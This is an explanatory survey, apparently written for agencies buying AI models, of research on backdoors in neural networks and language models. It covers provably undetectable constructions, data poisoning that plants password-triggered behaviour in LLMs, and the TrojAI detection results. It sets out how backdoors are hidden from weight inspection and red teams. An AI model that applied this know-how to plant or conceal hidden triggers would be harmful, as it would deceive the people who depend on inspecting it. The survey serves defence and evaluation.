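Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended the white-box guarantee to networks of any design. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs that hides how they work. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten version came from. They convert a neural network into a logical circuit, obfuscate the circuit, and convert the result back into a network. Assuming one-way functions and this kind of obfuscation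 exist, they prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

The theorem covers only vendors who obfuscate a model before release, whatever method they used to train it. It shows that when both obfuscate, a dishonest vendor looks like an honest one. Vendors have a motive to obfuscate, because weights can reveal trade secrets and training data, but the theorem does not apply if a buyer insists on ordinary weights. Obfuscation of this strength is also far too slow for practical use at present, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

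With a language model, an attacker can't hide a signature in the last digits of a number because the input consists of words. The attacker can instead use steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. The theorem for language models assumes that the attacker has a suitable steganographic function.

According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns and colleagues (2024) compiled cryptographic functions into modules and placed these in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that no efficient adversary can trigger the planted behaviour without the key, even with full access to the weights. A red team, which tries to provoke bad behaviour by submitting inputs, would therefore not find it. But the backdoor isn't fully white-box undetectable, so an inspector may be able to tell that the model contains something unusual.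 An agency could then reject the model without knowing what the module does.

### Classifiers that people use

Two papers from May 2026 describe attempts to apply these ideas to ordinary image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start from a pre-trained classifier. They add a faint pattern along a secret direction to some of the weights in its last layers and cover it with random noise. Through this pattern, a small change in the image pushes the classifier toward the class the attacker wants.

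Choudhary and colleagues prove that detecting the pattern their backdoor adds to the weights is at least as hard as sparse PCA. A pre-trained model has only one set of weights, so they had to construct a reference model to compare with the backdoored one. It consists of the original weights plus the same kind of noise, without the pattern. Their theorem is therefore about deciding whether a noisy model also contains a backdoor. Eggen and colleagues object that no ordinary training run produces such a reference model. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that the noisy model gives the same answers as the original, under a condition on how clearly the original separates the classes. They argue that a fair detector shouldn't reject the noisy model, and therefore can't reject the backdoored one either.

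This is a reasonable standard for a public repository that must not turn away harmless models, but an agency can be stricter. If it has a trusted copy of the original, it can compare hashes, see that the weights have changed, and refuse the file without deciding whether the noise hides a backdoor. The theorem matters most when the attacker is the original publisher and no trusted copy exists.

The experiments covered three network designs and three image collections. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.5%, 93.5% and 99.6% for the three designs. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If the noisy reference model answers like the original, a tester could apparently distinguish it from the backdoored model by measuring accuracy, at least where the drop was large. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, which says only that a tester's best advantage eventually shrinks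 towards zero as networks grow. But it suggests that the guarantee may not yet hold at the sizes tested.

Separately from the proof, Choudhary and colleagues ran three published detectors on their models. The detectors, which other researchers had designed for other backdoors, mostly failed, with a mean advantage of 0.12. This result doesn't show how well a new detector could do.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that detecting their backdoor is intractable in practice for a buyer who has no clean model for comparison. An image classifier has to learn internal directions that separate one class from another. They amplify the direction between a source class and a target class in the last layer of the trained model, so that a certain change to an image pushes it across the boundary. They argue that detecting this means deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights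 came from.

The evidence is again experimental. In two common types of network, trained on everyday photographs and on medical images, the attack worked consistently with a negligible loss of accuracy. Five published defences could not neutralise it without making the model unusable. The paper's explanation is more unsettling. If every trained classifier contains directions that an attacker can exploit, the attacker only needs to find and strengthen one. It is then hard to say what a certificate of "no backdoor" would exclude, since even a clean model would have a weaker form of the same flaw.

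### Hidden from tests of any speed

All the proofs described so far limit the tester to efficient methods. Bogdanov and colleagues removed this limit in July 2026. They consider deep networks whose first layer is a table A of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. This layer compresses n input values into m, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes it. The attacker picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s and draws A so that Az, the layer's output for z, is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, adding z to an input x barely changes the first layer's output, so the later layers give nearly the same result for both inputs.

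Bogdanov and colleagues then bound the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any test could have, however long it ran. The bound is √(m/n), up to constants and logarithms. It goes to zero as the compression gets stronger, but only slowly, and they give a simple test that achieves about this advantage by summing the squares of all the weights in the first layer. In an honest layer, this sum has mean mn and standard deviation √(2mn). The backdoor removes one degree of freedom from each of the m rows, which lowers the mean by about m.

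For a photograph with n = 150,528 values and m = 388, the total falls by 388 against a spread of about 10,800, and the test's advantage is about 0.014. In the small network that Bogdanov and colleagues built, n was 784 and m was 256, so the total falls by 256 against a spread of about 630, and the advantage is roughly 0.16. "Statistically undetectable" therefore describes the photograph case reasonably well, but it is a rather poor description of the small network.

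This backdoor lets the attacker find two different inputs that the model treats as almost the same. Without z, nobody can efficiently find such a pair, under the usual assumptions about lattices. Unlike the other backdoors, it can't make the classifier call a tank a civilian car, but Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use it to create false matches or missed matches in a sensitive system. They also see a legitimate use, in which the trainer reveals z, or proves knowledge of it, to show who trained the model. The backdoor itself would then be a kind of provenance record.

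The theorem requires that no later layer amplify or shrink differences in its input too much. This excludes ordinary classifiers, which compress many internal values into a few classes, so the demonstration used a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. A simple classifier using these lists was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so learning is still possible under these restrictions.

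In a separate test on single layers, the secret z made the layer's output more than a hundred million times smaller than the smallest output three search methods found without it. But Bogdanov and colleagues made these backdoors much stronger than their theorem allows. They expect efficient tests would still fail to detect them, but leave the proof to future work.

### What the proofs cover

| Construction | What the attacker controls | Networks | Proven guarantee |
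|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature check | Finished weights | Any classifier | No efficient test that only queries the model can detect it |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | Random draws | One hidden layer that training leaves fixed | No efficient test of the weights can detect it |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Finished weights, before obfuscation | Any network that an honest vendor would also obfuscate | No efficient test of the weights can detect it |
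| Draguns and colleagues | Finished weights | Language models with added cryptographic modules | Nobody can efficiently trigger it without the key |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Finished weights | Pre-trained image classifiers | Hard to tell from a noisy copy of the original |
| Eggen and colleagues | Finished weights | Image classifiers of two common types | None (a conjecture) |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random draws | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and no later compression | No test at all has more than a small advantage |

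These theorems establish that undetectable backdoors exist for certain kinds of network, but they don't imply that a typical backdoor is undetectable. An attacker who adds mislabelled photographs to a training set gets whatever weights training produces, and the proofs don't rule out detecting the backdoor from those weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably fail their definition of undetectability, because known statistical methods find traces of them.

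The results also do not show that anyone has put a provably undetectable backdoor in a large language model. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues requires obfuscation that nobody can run at that scale, and the backdoor of Draguns and colleagues may be visible in the weights. The constructions that rely on random draws need a layer that training never changes, but language model developers normally train every layer.

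The guarantees also describe what happens as the security parameter grows. They don't specify how large a network must be before detection becomes infeasible, and for a small network the underlying problem may be easy. For example, Bogdanov and colleagues note that a standard lattice algorithm will recover the secret from a small layer if the attacker makes the backdoor too strong. A vendor or critic who cites these theorems about a specific model should be able to give its parameters and estimate how much computation the best known attack would take, as cryptographers do for encryption keys.

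Every construction in the table requires control of the weights or the random draws. The vendor controls both, and an insider at the vendor or a supplier of the model it started from may too, but an outsider who publishes poisoned web pages controls neither. An agency that trained its vehicle classifier from scratch with its own random numbers would be safe from all of these constructions, provided nobody had tampered with its software, but its photographs could still be poisoned.

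## Can a backdoor planted through training data be hidden as securely?

An attacker who can only poison training data can't use the cryptographic constructions. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the most common kind of poisoning can't provide similar protection, even with a cleverly chosen trigger.

A trigger can be a rule that countless inputs satisfy, such as a certain sentence structure. Blocking these inputs one by one achieves little because the attacker can always write another, so the defender needs to know the rule. In the signature construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, only the holder of the secret key can make inputs that activate the backdoor, however many examples other people see. Kaneko asks whether poisoned data could install a rule that is equally hard to recover.

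### Installing a rule means learning it

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker supplies a set S of m examples labelled according to V. For the vehicle classifier, these could be photographs of marked tanks labelled "civilian car" and of unmarked tanks labelled "tank". The training code, the starting weights and the random draws do not depend on V, so everything the model learns about the rule comes from the labels.

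Suppose the attack works, and the model shows the planted behaviour on nearly all new triggers and on almost no other inputs. Anyone can then find out whether a new input is a trigger by running the model and checking for the planted behaviour. In symbols, this test is

h(x) = B(Train(S), x),

where Train(S) is the finished model and B returns 1 if the planted behaviour appears. If the model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the error rate of h is at most the larger of the two. Training has therefore turned m labelled examples into a program that classifies new inputs correctly, which is the definition of learning the rule.

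Therefore, if no efficient algorithm can learn V from examples, no efficient training procedure can install it, because that procedure would itself learn V from examples. If some procedure does install V, a defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and obtain the rule.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the model must get the key from either its input or its weights. A defender with full access can read a key that arrives with the input. A key in the weights can only have got there through the labels, so the argument above applies. Kaneko extends the result to poisoned preference data that the attacker could have computed from labelled examples.

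### Rules that models could and could not learn

Kaneko tested the argument on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each rule, one copy of a model served as the attacker and learned to give a fixed response to triggers. Another copy served as the defender and learned from the same number of labelled examples to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers.

In the main experiment, the inputs were sequences of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret multiplier, added the products, divided the sum by 1,024, and counted the sequence as a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. For example, with two numbers and multipliers 500 and 300, the input (3, 7) gives 3,600 and a remainder of 528, so it is a trigger.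 Changing the 3 to a 4 gives 4,100 and a remainder of 4, so it isn't. Similar inputs can get opposite labels, and gradient descent has no gradual improvement to follow.

The table includes three published attacks on language models that Kaneko also re-tested. All results are for 10,000 triggered examples. Accuracy is the average of the share of triggers and the share of non-triggers that a model handled correctly, so 50% is no better than chance.

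| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret multipliers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

Both number rules depended on a secret, but the models could learn only one of them. With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. The published attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, which gave them no advantage against a defender who had labelled examples. In these tests, they also fired on 9–18% of untriggered inputs, which ordinary testing would probably expose.

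The hard rule is related to the lattice problems behind modern encryption, but 16 numbers are far too few for cryptographic security. Kaneko relies instead on the fact that gradient descent is known to fail on rules of this type. The experiment supports the claim that ordinary training can't install such a rule, but it doesn't establish that a better algorithm couldn't recover it.

In another experiment, Kaneko looked for the smallest sample that the attacker and the defender each needed to bring the error down to 5%. An input was a trigger if it contained all of k particular strings, with k from 1 to 10. The tested sample sizes rose in roughly threefold steps from 30 to 10,000. For every k, the typical attacker and defender needed the same sample size or sizes one step apart, and where they differed, the defender needed more.

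### Where the defender's examples come from

Kaneko assumes that the defender has labelled examples representative of the triggers. This is a strong assumption. If the attacker used 250 poisoned documents, a defender who copies the attacker's procedure may need as many examples. An agency with hundreds of photographs of marked vehicles, each known to activate the backdoor, would already know that the model was compromised, but before deployment it would normally have no such photographs.

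Kaneko tested one way around this, generating the examples by trigger inversion. A published tool, PICCOLO, searched the backdoored model for strings likely to activate the backdoor, and the model's own responses supplied the labels. For one or two strings, the defender did as well as with perfect labels. From three to eight strings, it needed about one step more data. At nine strings, some of the five runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and at ten, most did.

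Kaneko is too generous in concluding that a defender can start from access to the weights alone. The search also used the planted response, looking for inputs that made the model likely to produce it, and an agency that suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know what the backdoor does.

Even a successful reconstruction has limited value, because the rule only sorts inputs that somebody already has. A defender who can recognise the planted behaviour could sort them by running the model. The rule is more useful when the behaviour looks normal. For example, "civilian car" is an ordinary answer, so a filter that flagged marked vehicles would help an operator. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing the rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists, triggering it once or removing it.

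The result would probably help most after an incident. If investigators traced the failures to one subcontractor, they would find the poisoned photographs through the provenance record, and those photographs are the labelled examples they need.

### Poisoning that falls outside the proof

The proof requires the attacker's training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later operates. It therefore does not cover clean-label attacks, such as the one in which the attacker subtly alters photographs of civilian cars. It also does not seem to cover the most effective pretraining attack in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, which used documents that stated the planted rule in prose. An attacker could use such a document to describe a rule that no one could learn from examples, although anyone who found the document could read the rule.

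In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) optimised poisoned texts so that training on them would change a model in nearly the same way as training on a secret prompt and its secret response, neither of which appeared in the training data. The attacker had to know the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. In models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights, poisoning less than 0.005% of tokens was enough to place the secret response among the most likely continuations of the prompt, with no significant loss of performance on standard tests. This is a weaker effect than making a model write the response. Bouaziz and colleagues wanted to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data, but a malicious attacker could use the same method.

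A reader of the training data would not see the secret in these texts, and a tester would have almost no chance of guessing the prompt. But nobody has proved that an inspector couldn't recover it from the weights. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) also provides experimental evidence, not a proof. Its poisoned data, which can plant password-triggered behaviour, survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite training data, even though the defender knew the poisoning method.

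### A defender who sees the trigger once

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has no collection of triggers and only has to judge the input at hand. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
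4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must decide which it is.

The defender sees the complete description of the function. The trigger has to be random. If the attacker knew it in advance, they could choose f and f* so that each looked like a backdoored version of the other, and the defender could only guess.

If functions of the relevant kind are easy to learn, the defender has a good way to detect triggers. The function is right almost everywhere, so the defender trains a new model on its outputs for random inputs, then runs the new model on the suspicious input. If the two outputs differ, the input is probably a trigger. In the vehicle example, nothing in the classifier's outputs for unmarked vehicles would teach the new model to label a marked tank a civilian car.

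The sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough to miss the altered inputs. If f* differs from f on one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 random inputs has about an 82% chance of containing none of the altered ones. The defender repeats the procedure with new samples and takes a majority vote, so altered inputs are very unlikely to decide the outcome.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of this kind can assign every possible combination of labels. This measure of the functions' flexibility is enormous for large networks, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers. They also prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defender can protect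 it. Sometimes defence takes much less computation than learning. For a decision tree of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to check how deep in the tree the input lands.

If the class includes all programs of moderate size, an attacker can use obfuscation to hide a backdoor from every efficient defender. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, changes its answer on the trigger x*, and obfuscates the resulting program. The defender can't recover the original answer by training a new model, because the answers have no learnable pattern, and the obfuscation hides the change. Even given the full program and the trigger, the defender does barely better than guessing whether there is a backdoor. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, as does the white-box theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues.

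The attacker in this game chooses the backdoored function directly, whereas a poisoner supplies examples and has to accept whatever function training produces. Kaneko therefore holds that the obfuscation barrier doesn't arise for poisoning through labels. Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though a trained network may be obscure in a looser sense. They add that a defender who had the key used to build the original function could easily spot the trigger, and they suggest studying defenders who know more about how a model was made. A detailed training record could help such a defender, even though it certifies nothing by itself.

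The main limitation is that the guarantee assumes a random trigger. A real enemy would choose the trigger, so the guarantee does not carry over directly to the vehicle classifier.

### Triggers that are ordinary features

Poisoned data can also be hard to recognise when the attacker uses no cryptography. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left every label correct. A model trained on the result was more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" if it contained a hat. The altered pictures were fairly realistic, and a cat in a hat is still a cat, so it is unclear what a detector should have flagged.

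They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on the unaltered collection answer "tennis ball". They argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, the difference between a trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) concludes on statistical grounds that, under very general conditions, no method can detect backdoors without knowing something about the attacker's strategy.

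The training data alone doesn't determine what counts as a backdoor, whereas in the cryptographic results a backdoor exists but no efficient test can find it.

Khaddaj and colleagues show that existing defences all rely on assumptions that an attacker can violate, for instance that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples look unusual inside the network. They instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature's strength is how much adding one training example that contains it changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. An attacker can't easily violate this assumption, because a backdoor that works must have a strong effect.

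They tested the idea on eight attacks on a collection of small images, with 1.5% to 10% of the training data poisoned. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of the data to estimate the strengths. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples, or 20% in one case, and trained again. Accuracy on triggered images, which had ranged from 11% to 76%, rose to between 83% and 85%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

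Nobody could train 100,000 copies of a large language model. The poisoned shares were also thousands of times larger than those in the pretraining experiments with 250 documents. In one of the eight attacks, the estimate failed at first because half of the data already contained enough poison to teach the backdoor fully. Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by training on smaller parts of the data, but they already knew which examples were poisoned.

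### Which routes come with a proof

The provable results follow the routes of entry fairly closely.

| Route of entry | Proof that the backdoor is hidden | What custody controls can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | None known; Kaneko rules out one kind for poisoning through labels | Show that the data, poisoned or not, hasn't changed |
| Training code and randomness | Yes, for networks with a random layer that training leaves fixed | Restrict who runs the code and fix the source of the random numbers |
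| Direct edits to the weights | Yes, under conditions such as an obfuscated model or a noisy reference copy | Restrict who can change the weights and reveal edits made after signing |
| Conversion for deployment | None in the published attacks, which evaded particular detectors | Record the tool and settings, and sign the result |

The backdoor attacks with the strongest proofs of undetectability require access that an organisation can restrict and log. For example, the backdoored training run in Bogdanov and colleagues' construction differs from the honest one only in how it generates the random numbers for one layer, so controlling the source of those numbers would stop the attack. Custody controls do not stop poisoned data, but as Choudhary and colleagues note, no poisoning attack comes with a formal guarantee that the backdoor will stay hidden from every efficient detector.

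This division is less reassuring if the attacker is the vendor, who controls the weights and the random draws from the start. The lack of a proof also doesn't make a poisoned model easy to catch, since Kaneko's theorem doesn't directly help a defender who has no triggered examples. Kaneko leaves open whether an attacker could get cryptographic protection by optimising training inputs against a secret key, but knows of no poisoning attack that has done so.

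## How well do detectors find planted backdoors?

An attacker who only poisons data has no guarantee that the backdoor will stay hidden, so a good enough detector might catch it. Most evidence on how well detectors work comes from TrojAI, IARPA's backdoor programme, which produced its last test set in December 2024. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

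TrojAI assumed a buyer who receives a finished model and knows little about its training. The programme's web page, IARPA's *TrojAI*, gives an example similar to the vehicle classifier, in which a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues could learn to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. IARPA wanted software that would detect such backdoors before deployment. ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International led the research teams, which included several universities. NIST and three other laboratories designed and ran the tests.

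The testers trained 19,264 models for 27 test sets and planted a backdoor in about half of the models. For each set, they published some models for teams to develop their detectors on and kept the rest secret. A team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, NIST ran it on machines with no network connection, and the team got back a score. Teams could submit about twice a day, so they might have learned something about the secret models by trial and error. To check for this, the testers held back a further group of models for most sets.

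The first backdoors were simple, such as a coloured polygon that made a classifier misread a traffic sign. The testers then made detection harder by putting up to four triggers in one model and by using triggers that worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. Other triggers were photo filters that changed the whole image. The testers also published fewer example models over time, from 1,000 in the first image round to 12 in the first language-model round, because a real buyer wouldn't have many.

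The programme's main measure became the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

An official can't tell from an AUC alone how many false alarms to expect. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models followed two bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUC of 0.93 would then catch 79% of backdoored models if the agency accepted false alarms on 10% of clean ones, but only 41% if it accepted them on 1%.

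In the early rounds, the main measure was cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, so teams learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1. One detector in the August 2020 round ranked models moderately well, with an AUC of 0.71, but had a cross-entropy of 6.19, so it must often have assigned a probability near 1 to the wrong answer. An official therefore shouldn't take a detector's "2% chance of a backdoor" literally without evidence that its probabilities are accurate.

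### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights. In its usual form it works as follows:

1. The analyst collects many models of the same kind and knows which ones have a backdoor.
2. A program computes summary figures for each layer, such as the smallest and largest weights, the mean, the spread, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
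3. A standard classifier learns which combinations of figures go with backdoors.
4. The program computes the same figures for the suspect model, and the classifier returns a probability that it has a backdoor.

Most of these figures stay the same if someone reorders the units in a layer, which matters because the order is arbitrary.

A method from the University of California San Diego shows why a backdoor might leave a trace. The last layer of a classifier computes the score of class k as Σⱼ Wₖⱼhⱼ plus a constant, where W holds the layer's weights and hⱼ is the output of unit j in the previous layer, which is never negative in most common networks. Suppose a trigger makes the classifier label every vehicle a "civilian car". That class must then get the highest score for inputs with many different internal features, so its row of W tends to accumulate large positive values.

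The analyst adds up each row and checks whether one total is an outlier. Suppose the totals for the four vehicle types are 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 6.0. The gap between the two largest totals is 3.6, and the full range is 3.9. Their ratio is 0.92, above the limit of 0.83 that Dixon's outlier test sets for four values at 95% confidence, so the analyst would suspect "civilian car", the class with the total of 6.0. The method is meant for triggers that work on every class. If the mark affected only tanks, the "civilian car" total would be less likely to stand out.

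Another method applies logistic regression directly to the weights. The analyst subtracts the weights of a clean reference model and keeps the 1,000 or so most informative differences. This works well when the models all started from the same original. When they started from different random weights, a given position in a layer has no consistent meaning across models, so the researchers sorted each layer's weights by size before comparing them. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one small image network and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a larger one, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 for one type of network fine-tuned from a common original.

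The analyst needs to know how the model was made to choose the right method, and a provenance record can supply that information. Reese and colleagues report that detection became significantly easier when models came from one known original, because detectors could examine what had changed. Provenance controls therefore make some detectors considerably better.

Weight analysis becomes less reliable as models grow. When the ICSI researchers varied model size but kept the data and type of trigger fixed, detection got worse as size increased. A simplified calculation shows one reason. Suppose a trigger has to raise some score by δ, and N weights each multiply a signal of about 1. Raising every weight by δ/N is enough. As N grows, both the change to each weight and the overall size of the change, √(N·(δ/N)²) = δ/√N, shrink, while the ordinary variation among the weights doesn't.

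The ICSI researchers also give a practical reason why backdoors are harder to detect in larger models. Larger models yield more summary figures, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, and large models are expensive to train. The researchers caution that different network designs are hard to compare, but still find the trend plausible. A simple task on a large network is probably the worst case for the defender, because the network has a lot of unused capacity in which an attacker can hide a backdoor.

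### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor if the model had one. For the vehicle classifier, the analyst would take some clean photographs x and a candidate answer t, such as "civilian car". A mask m determines which pixels the candidate trigger covers, and a pattern p determines their colours, so the altered photograph is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p.

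The program then adjusts m and p in small steps to reduce

L(f(x′), t) + λ·|m|,

averaged over the photographs. L is the loss when the model f gives an answer other than t, |m| is the area the pattern covers, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patterns. This is the same gradient descent that trains a model, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The analyst repeats the search for every possible answer and compares the results. Turning every vehicle into a supply truck might require repainting a third of each photograph. If a mark covering 1% of the picture turns every vehicle into a civilian car, the model probably has a backdoor.

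A recovered pattern is much stronger evidence than an unusual statistic, because the analyst can put it on new photographs and see how the model responds. But each search has to run the model many times, and the number of searches grows with the number of possible answers. K-Arm, a method from the Purdue University team, reduces the computation by concentrating on answers for which the pattern is shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two older methods.

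Scanning time matters even more for object detection, where a model marks every object in a scene and the trigger may affect any of them. TrojAI gave teams ten minutes per model in one round, but the older scanners took an average of 50 hours. The Purdue team's ODSCAN searches only the most suspicious class pairs and image regions, and finishes in a few hundred seconds. On 594 models, about half of them backdoored, its average detection accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification.

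Text is harder to search because a program can't change a word slightly. PICCOLO, the Purdue team's trigger inversion tool for text models, represents an unknown word as a probability for each word in the vocabulary and adjusts these probabilities. It doesn't recover the exact trigger, so it also checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words. It achieved an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models, roughly half of them backdoored.

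SRI's detector for simulated agents measures how much an agent's decisions change when each part of what it sees changes slightly, without reconstructing a trigger. Seeing lava made a clean agent less likely to move forward, but a backdoored agent lacked this aversion even when no trigger was present. The detector had an AUC of 0.99 in one round and, without further tuning, 0.98 in the next, which used new environments. This is probably the best case of transfer in the programme.

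### Results by task

The table shows the best AUC the teams reported for each method in nine of the later rounds. The last column includes SRI's agent detectors, which Reese and colleagues group with trigger inversion.

| Task | Round | Models in the secret test | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
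| Image classification | September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simulated agents | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simulated agents, varied environments | August 2023 | 296 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | August 2023 | 240 | 0.97 | Not reported |
| Android malware detection | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic analysis | February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
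| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | Not reported | 1.00 |

Many of these results are impressive. Weight analysis is also fast, and in some rounds the ICSI method took about ten minutes to analyse all the models. An agency that screened small, specialised models with both methods would probably catch most backdoors of the kinds that TrojAI planted.

But results vary a lot between rounds that look similar. Between the two object detection rounds, held six months apart, the best AUC for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75, and the logistic regression method fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. The August 2022 round used two network designs and a single dataset, whereas the February 2023 round mixed several of each. A classifier trained on example models does better when all the models are alike. Trigger inversion held up better in the second round, and Reese and colleagues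 consider it arguably the more successful approach overall, especially as models grew.

### Detectors that fit one test

The testers took three consecutive image classification rounds and ran each round's detectors on the models from the other two. The Purdue team's detectors from the earliest round did well on that round's models, generalised a little to the middle round and did poorly on the last. None of the team's detectors from the middle round worked well on the last round. Its detectors from the last round did well on the earliest models and reasonably well on the middle ones. A detector from ARM and the University of California San Diego did well in the middle round and poorly in the other two.

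Reese and colleagues count the later detectors' broader generalisation as a success. For an official, it matters more that detectors were better at recognising kinds of backdoor their designers had already seen than kinds that came later, because an agency needs protection from new kinds. All three rounds also used image classifiers, so the models in them varied much less than those an agency might buy.

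Some detectors also memorised their training examples. Several early submissions from the Purdue team in the last of these rounds did very well on the published models and poorly on the secret ones, though later submissions narrowed the gap. The testers found no sign that teams had fitted their detectors to the secret models through repeated submissions. A detector's score on models its developer could see is therefore weak evidence, and an agency that buys a scanner should test it on models the vendor has never seen.

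Detectors transferred even less well between types of AI. A method that works on images often fails on text, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt even a sound basic idea to a new domain. Detectors that examine only a model's weights are easier to apply elsewhere, but they need a new set of clean and backdoored example models each time. An agency with an unusual model might have to train dozens of similar ones to check it.

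### Natural trojans and false alarms

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Sometimes a detector flagged a clean model that was just bad at telling two classes apart. Other times it found a pattern that worked as a trigger, although nobody had planted it.

Reese and colleagues call these patterns natural trojans. A model that has only seen cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker who discovered this could exploit it much like a planted trigger. The vehicle classifier might have learned to recognize supply trucks by their canvas covers, so a sheet of canvas would be enough to disguise a tank. Trigger inversion finds such weaknesses because it searches only for inputs that change the answer, regardless of how the model came to respond to them.

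The Purdue team's Ex-Ray tries to distinguish planted backdoors from patterns that occur naturally. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes a model label tanks as supply trucks. Ex-Ray first uses clean photographs to find the smallest set of internal units whose values, when swapped between tanks and trucks, also swap the model's answers. It then identifies the units through which the pattern acts. If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern is probably supplying ordinary truck features, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17% to 41%, another by 25% and a third by 2% to 15%.

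Distinguishing planted backdoors from natural trojans helps in deciding whether an attacker has tampered with a model. But an agency that filters out natural trojans to reduce false alarms also discards warnings about weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. It would be better to record the two kinds of finding separately and fix both.

### Weak and narrow backdoors

Researchers at Indiana University, another TrojAI team, studied what makes a backdoor easy or hard to detect. They compare two distributions of inputs and answers, the honest one and the one that the backdoored model has in effect learned. The distance d between them is the total variation distance, the same measure that Bogdanov and colleagues used for whole models. For an idealised backdoor whose triggered inputs are more common in the backdoored distribution than in the honest one, they prove that

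(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·P ≤ d ≤ (β/Z)·P.

P is the probability that the attacker's trigger would work on an ordinary input. Δ measures how much the backdoor changes the model's answers on triggered inputs. β compares how common triggered inputs are in the backdoored distribution with how common the matching clean inputs are in the honest distribution. κ compares how common the clean and triggered versions are within the honest distribution, and Z is a scaling factor.

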